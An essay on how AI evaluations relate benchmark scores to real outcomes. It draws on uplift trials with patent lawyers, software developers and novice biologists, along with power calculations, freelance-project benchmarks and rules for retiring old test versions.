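In 1949 the psychologist Robert Thorndike distinguished the ultimate criterion, which is everything an employer eventually wants from a worker, from the more immediate results that employers use in its place. For a research agent, the ultimate criterion might be how much its work adds to knowledge, but nobody can measure that before the agent is obsolete. An evaluator could instead record whether the supervising researcher keeps the agent's result, whether another group reproduces it, or whether anyone builds on it. The supervisor's decision takes only days, but it is an opinion, like a grade. Reproduction takes months and follow-up work takes years, but both are closer to what people want from research.

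A criterion is also a measurement, so it can fail in the same ways as a test. Lines of code don't measure whether anyone wants the program, and sales depend on advertising as well as quality. Random error in the criterion also makes a good test look worse. The correlation an evaluator should expect to see is the true correlation multiplied by the square root of the criterion's reliability (the share of its variance that isn't noise). If a score correlates .60 with real success but half the variance in the success ratings is noise, the evaluator should expect to see about .42.

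People's impressions can be wrong in a consistent direction. In a METR trial in early 2025, experienced programmers took about 20% longer with AI tools, yet estimated afterwards that the tools had made them about 20% faster. A company that used a staff survey as its criterion would have got the direction of the effect wrong.

A criterion can also be too similar to the test. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, a commentary by thezvi, describes a METR report on how much AI speeds up research at Anthropic. METR estimated that capabilities were advancing at roughly twice their earlier rate (with an interval of about 1.3 to 3 times) and that AI itself probably caused most of the acceleration. Part of the evidence is faster growth on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines benchmark scores. If benchmarks overstate what models can do in real work, the index will too. Progress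 also depends on computing power and staff, so the share due to AI is harder to establish than the acceleration itself.

The best outcomes to compare test scores with often arrive late. METR (2026) notes that four new frontier models came out during an eight-week trial with novice biologists. By the time such a trial ends, its results describe old models, but they still help show whether a kind of test predicts anything useful.

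It therefore helps to choose at least two criteria with different faults and to define them before any results come in. The people who record the outcomes shouldn't know the test scores, because a supervisor who has heard that an agent is excellent may forgive its mistakes.

### What a system does alone and what people do with it

Many criteria concern what people can do with an AI system, but most benchmarks test the system alone. For example, an employer may want to know how much better its staff work with an AI tool, and a government may want to know whether a chatbot would let an amateur do something dangerous. Researchers use *uplift* to mean how much better people do with a system than similar people do without it.

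A system's own score does not determine its uplift. Suppose a job involves ten decisions, and one wrong decision ruins it. A model that advises correctly on 90% of such decisions would score 90% on a test of single questions, but a user who follows all its advice would finish the job only 35% of the time (0.9¹⁰). A user who catches and corrects half of the model's mistakes would finish 60% of the time (0.95¹⁰). If that user could finish 60% of such jobs unaided, the uplift would be zero.

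People's own skill after working with a system is another separate outcome. Market Business News' *AI improved patent drafts, but lasting skill gains depended on experience* describes an October 2026 working paper on a trial with 133 patent lawyers. Access to an AI drafting tool raised the quality of their drafts by 0.38 standard deviations after 90 days, enough to move an average draft to about the 65th percentile. Independent attorneys graded the drafts without knowing which lawyers had used AI. The lawyers later reviewed an application without AI. Those with at least seven years' experience had improved, but junior lawyers showed no average gain.

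A firm that buys the tool for better drafts would call this a success, but one that relies on drafting to train its juniors might not. Only 91 of the 133 lawyers completed the full protocol, so the results could be biased if those who left differed from those who stayed. Google funded the trial.

### The virology test and the novice trial

The Virology Capabilities Test, which the non-profit SecureBio published in 2025, consists of questions about how to fix problems in virology experiments. Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism* reports that about three dozen experts, each answering only part of the test, averaged 22%, while the latest models score 55% to 61% on their own. According to METR, OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94% of virologists on questions from their own specialties in early 2025. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) report that several companies released models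 with extra safeguards in 2025 because testing could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices to develop biological weapons.

Predicting what novices could do in a laboratory from these scores requires assuming that they can get the model's knowledge out of it and then act on it. Two studies tested parts of this assumption. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave novices eight sets of biology tasks to do on a computer. Those with language models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87). Accuracy was low in both groups, however. The blog post *Novice Uplift?* gives it as 5% with only the internet and 17% with language models.

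The other study, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026), took place in a laboratory. It randomly assigned 153 novices to work with the internet alone or with the internet and the best language models of mid-2025. The participants had 39 four-hour sessions to complete five tasks that together model the production of a virus. They had no human guidance or written protocols. The main outcome was completion of the three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with language models completed them, compared with five of the 76 without.

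| Measure | People without AI | Novices with AI | AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test | 22% (experts) | 28% | 55% to 61% |
| On-screen biology tasks | 5% (novices) | 17% | Not compared here |
| Core laboratory tasks | 6.6% (novices) | 5.2% | Not applicable |

These figures come from different models and different people, so the gaps between them are only a rough guide. Still, they suggest that novices fail to use much of a model's knowledge even on written questions, which involve no lab work.

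### What a null result can show

A trial that finds no significant effect may have been too small to detect one. Suppose the language models had truly doubled the completion rate, from 6.6% to 13.2%. With about 76 people in each group, the observed difference would vary around 6.6 percentage points with a standard error of about 4.8. The difference would have to exceed about 1.645 × 4.8, or 7.9 points, to be significant in a one-sided test at the 5% level. The trial therefore had roughly a 39% chance of detecting a doubling. Hong and colleagues calculate 36% for a doubling of the odds, a slightly smaller effect. The trial would have needed about 250 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling of the rate.

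The trial was weak because far fewer people succeeded than the researchers or forecasters had expected. Hong and colleagues had planned for completion rates of 18.8% without language models and 40.4% with them, and a panel of experts and experienced forecasters had predicted 12% and 27%. The observed difference was −1.4 percentage points, with a 95% interval of about −10 to +7. The interval excludes gains as large as the planned 22 points or the forecast 15 points, but not a doubling of the low completion rate the trial found.

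Hong and colleagues also pooled the results of all five tasks in an analysis they chose after the trial. They estimated that language models would make success on a typical task of this kind 1.4 times as likely (95% interval 0.74 to 2.62). The group with language models was also ahead at 21 of 22 recorded steps. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the same people appear at each step of a task, so someone who gets far in it counts several times. The data are most consistent with a modest benefit, but they don't establish one.

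The trial is evidence against the inference that models with expert-level scores would make novices much more likely to succeed in a laboratory. It does not show that the virology test is a poor measure of virology knowledge, because a model may be able to explain how to fix an experiment even if a novice fails to ask. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from the developer of a model called Beam, similarly describes the test as a measure of relevant knowledge, not of the ability to misuse biology from start to finish.

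### Bad advice or missing skill

One explanation was that laboratory work depends on *tacit knowledge*, the practical skill that people learn by doing and can't easily put into words. Participants in both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single language model, which suggests that demonstrations taught them something that text did not. The group with language models may also have used them poorly. About 40% of that group never uploaded an image, although 172 of the 279 questions in the version of the virology test that Beam's developer describes require one. But Hong and colleagues checked this in one task, and people who uploaded more images or used the models more did no better.

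In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) reexamined the chat transcripts and laboratory notebooks. In one task, participants first had to choose the right materials and method on a computer. The original analysis counted 56 of the 60 people who requested materials as choosing correctly, but many of them had requested several options, only some of which were right, and then used the wrong ones. The notebooks showed that only 29 of the 60 used both the right materials and the right method, and 12 of those 29 succeeded.

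Success at the hands-on stage could therefore have been as high as 12 out of 29, or 41%, compared with the 21% implied by the original coding. The 29 may have been more able than the other participants, who might not have reached 41% even with better advice. The reanalysis still changes the likely explanation, because much of the failure came at a stage that a language model could in principle have handled entirely, and the models often gave wrong advice. The reanalysis also shows that an error in a criterion can go unnoticed until the result is puzzling.

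Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models no longer make several of these mistakes and handle badly written questions better. They expect that future trials could show more uplift. They are predicting how people will perform from tests of models. The same kind of inference failed in 2025, but this time the tests cover a step where participants are known to have gone wrong. Nobody seems to have published a comparable laboratory trial with 2026 models.

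Even a clear result from such a trial would be an intermediate criterion, because the outcome governments care about is an attack. In Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters associated a fivefold uplift in a repeat of the trial with only a doubling in the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak. They evidently saw laboratory skill as one of several obstacles. No study can test that estimate directly, so decisions about safeguards will still depend on judgement as well as trials.

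### Code, releases and research tasks

Software companies have far more data on outcomes, but different measures give different results. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) found that AI tools raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, with no corresponding rise in downloads. If both figures applied to the same programmers, each release would involve about twice as much coding activity as before. The extra activity may consist of smaller steps, or people may not have time to review and test all the new code.

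An evaluator who measured productivity by coding activity would conclude that coding benchmarks predict large gains, while one who measured it by releases would expect much smaller gains. Downloads seem closest to what developers want, but users have limited time, so if every developer releases more software, the average program may gain no downloads even if it is better than before.

Randomised trials can separate the effect of AI from other changes, but they are becoming harder to run. Birchtree's *An update from the study that said devs were actually slower* (2026) quotes METR's explanation of why it changed the design of its programming trial. METR thought AI probably sped developers up more in early 2026 than a year earlier, but that selection effects had made its data very weak evidence of the size of the increase. For example, if the developers who gain most from AI refuse to work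 without it, a trial will include mainly those who gain less.

METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot that avoids this problem by giving every participant an AI model. Participants spent eight hours making a training script run faster, using either Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6. Those with Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to reach the performance that the others reached in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. That speed-up is relative to working with the older model, not to working without AI, and it may not apply to other research because the pilot covered only one task.

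OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports outcomes from the company's own research. It separates inputs, such as spending on coding agents, from the research process and its outputs. At list prices, the median researcher used $2,400 worth of agents a day in October, 62% more than in September. Heavy use shows that researchers value the agents, but it doesn't measure how much the agents improve the research. From March to October, the estimated share of two-to-four-hour research tasks that agents completed without help rose from 23% to 46%.

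Success rates varied widely around that average. Agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 35% of tasks that involved launching them and 25% of tasks that involved writing code to run finished models. The company's average is therefore a poor forecast for a team that mostly writes such code. These figures are OpenAI's own estimates of what agents do alone, so they don't directly measure how much faster its researchers work.

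### Complete freelance projects

Some tests use work that people have already paid for. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) uses 240 complete projects in fields such as architecture, game development and data analysis, mostly from freelancers. Half of the projects took a professional more than 11.5 hours. An agent gets the client's brief and files, and human evaluators compare its work with the professional's. A project counts as completed only if the agent's work is at least as good and a reasonable client would accept it.

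At the launch in October 2025, the best agent completed 2.5% of the projects, or about six. Much stronger models have appeared since, so this figure is a baseline rather than an estimate of current ability. In GDPval, from the same year, the best model matched or beat professionals in nearly half of the comparisons. The two tests differ in the length of the work, the mix of occupations and how much the instructions explain, so their results alone don't show which difference matters most.

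Mazeika and colleagues report that evaluators agreed more than 94% of the time. Because so few projects succeeded, that figure is weak evidence that the acceptances were reliable. Two evaluators who each accepted 2.5% of projects at random would agree about 95% of the time. Evaluators probably do agree on obvious failures, but a researcher would need a sample with many more good projects to check the acceptances.

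The index is closer to a real market than most benchmarks, but it leaves out physical work, projects that require dealing with other people, and work whose results take time to appear, such as improving a website's search ranking. The evaluators are also not the clients who paid for the work. A client who paid $200 for a design might have accepted a slightly worse one for $5, but this criterion counts the worse design as a failure. But a client might also reject good work because they had changed their mind.

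Companies can also build a test from their own needs. For *AlphaEval*, Lu, Xu and colleagues (2026) worked with seven companies to turn 94 real requirements into tasks. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 64.41 out of 100 in Anthropic's Claude Code but 53.45 in OpenAI's Codex, so a score for the model alone would be a poor guide to the product a company buys. In a survey of 27 AI companies, 63% had low confidence that a new model improved their product, and about a quarter had no explicit criteria for judging it.

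### When a score and an outcome disagree

A score and an outcome can disagree for at least five reasons. These require different studies, and it makes sense to start with the reasons an evaluator can check using existing data.

| Possible cause | Next study | What to revise if the study confirms it |
|---|---|---|
| Chance | Calculate how likely the study was to detect an effect that matters, then repeat it with enough participants | The margin of error on the claim |
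| A weak criterion | Recheck the records behind the outcome and add a second outcome with different faults | The criterion |
| A different setting | Rerun some test tasks under the outside conditions, changing one condition at a time | The claim, by limiting it to the tested setting, or the tasks, by adding the new conditions |
| Human use | Give the same tasks to the system alone, to people with it and to people without it | The claim, by stating who uses the system, and the tasks, by including users |
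| An omitted component | Supply the suspected component and see whether success rises | The account of the task, then the tasks |

A power calculation shows that the novice trial could have missed a doubling by chance, and the notebooks show that one of the recorded outcomes was wrong. Neither check required new participants. A repeat of the trial could make progress through the steps a main outcome from the start, since so few people finish. It could also add a group that receives verified answers to the on-screen steps. If that group does much better than the group with language models, bad advice was the main obstacle. If it does no better, a lack of practical skill or time is the more likely cause.

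An extra group of this kind need not cost much, since METR says that most of the trial's $1.9 million cost was fixed. That total is between METR's estimates for two leading biology benchmarks ($0.4 million and $2.9 million). Staff time was scarcer than money, because four people spent more than a year on the project.

A score and an outcome can disagree for several reasons at once. Suppose a coding agent passes its tests, but the company using it releases little more software. The company may have unusual tools, its staff may not trust the agent, and its releases may follow a monthly schedule regardless of coding speed. An evaluator who stops at the first plausible cause will probably revise the wrong thing. Evaluators are especially tempted to blame the criterion when a score looks too high and to accept it when the score looks right, so they should apply the same checks to a few cases where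 score and outcome agree.

Each revision to the account of a task is a new hypothesis that needs new evidence. If an evaluator sees novices follow bad advice and adds "recognising bad advice" to the account, the next step is to test whether the revised account predicts which participants in a second trial will fail.

### When to keep an old version and when to retire it

Revising a test makes its new scores hard to compare with the old ones. Suppose last year's model scored 60% on the old version and this year's model scores 85% on a corrected version. Reporting a 25-point rise would mix progress with the effect of the correction. If last year's model scores 68% on the corrected version, the rise on the same test is 17 points. Evaluators should therefore run both versions on several systems of different strengths before they drop the old one. They should do this promptly, because developers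 withdraw old models.

Every report also has to state which version of the test produced the score. Beam's developer used only the 107 questions that need no images, out of 279 in the set it describes, while Hindustan Times reports that the full virology test has 322. A score on the 107 questions can't be compared with a score on either full set, and it doesn't measure the ability to interpret images, which laboratory work requires.

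An old version of a test is worth keeping while its scores still separate the systems being compared and its faults affect them about equally. It should be retired when models have learned its answers, when its known errors are as large as the differences between systems' scores, or when nearly every system scores close to the maximum. On a test of 300 questions, a score of 95% has a standard error of about 1.3 percentage points, so small differences near the maximum mean little. Stating these conditions in advance makes it harder to retire a test just because its results are inconvenient.

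A test can become useless for one claim and remain useful for another. While models scored below experts on biology tests, companies could cite the low scores as a reason to think the models would add little risk. METR points out that most of these tests no longer support this argument. But the virology test can still show whether a new model knows more than the models in a past trial. METR proposes running trials about twice a year and using benchmarks to check each new model in between. This requires keeping the version of each benchmark that the models in the trial took. It also assumes that a company can tighten its safeguards if the next trial finds a problem, which it can't do once anyone can download the model.

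Criteria can also change. Lu and colleagues observe that experts' standards evolve. If experts come to expect more as AI improves, a system's grades could stay flat while its work gets better. An evaluator can detect this by keeping a fixed sample of old work and mixing it, unlabelled, into each new round of grading. If the same reports averaged 70 last year and average 60 now, the graders are about 10 points stricter.
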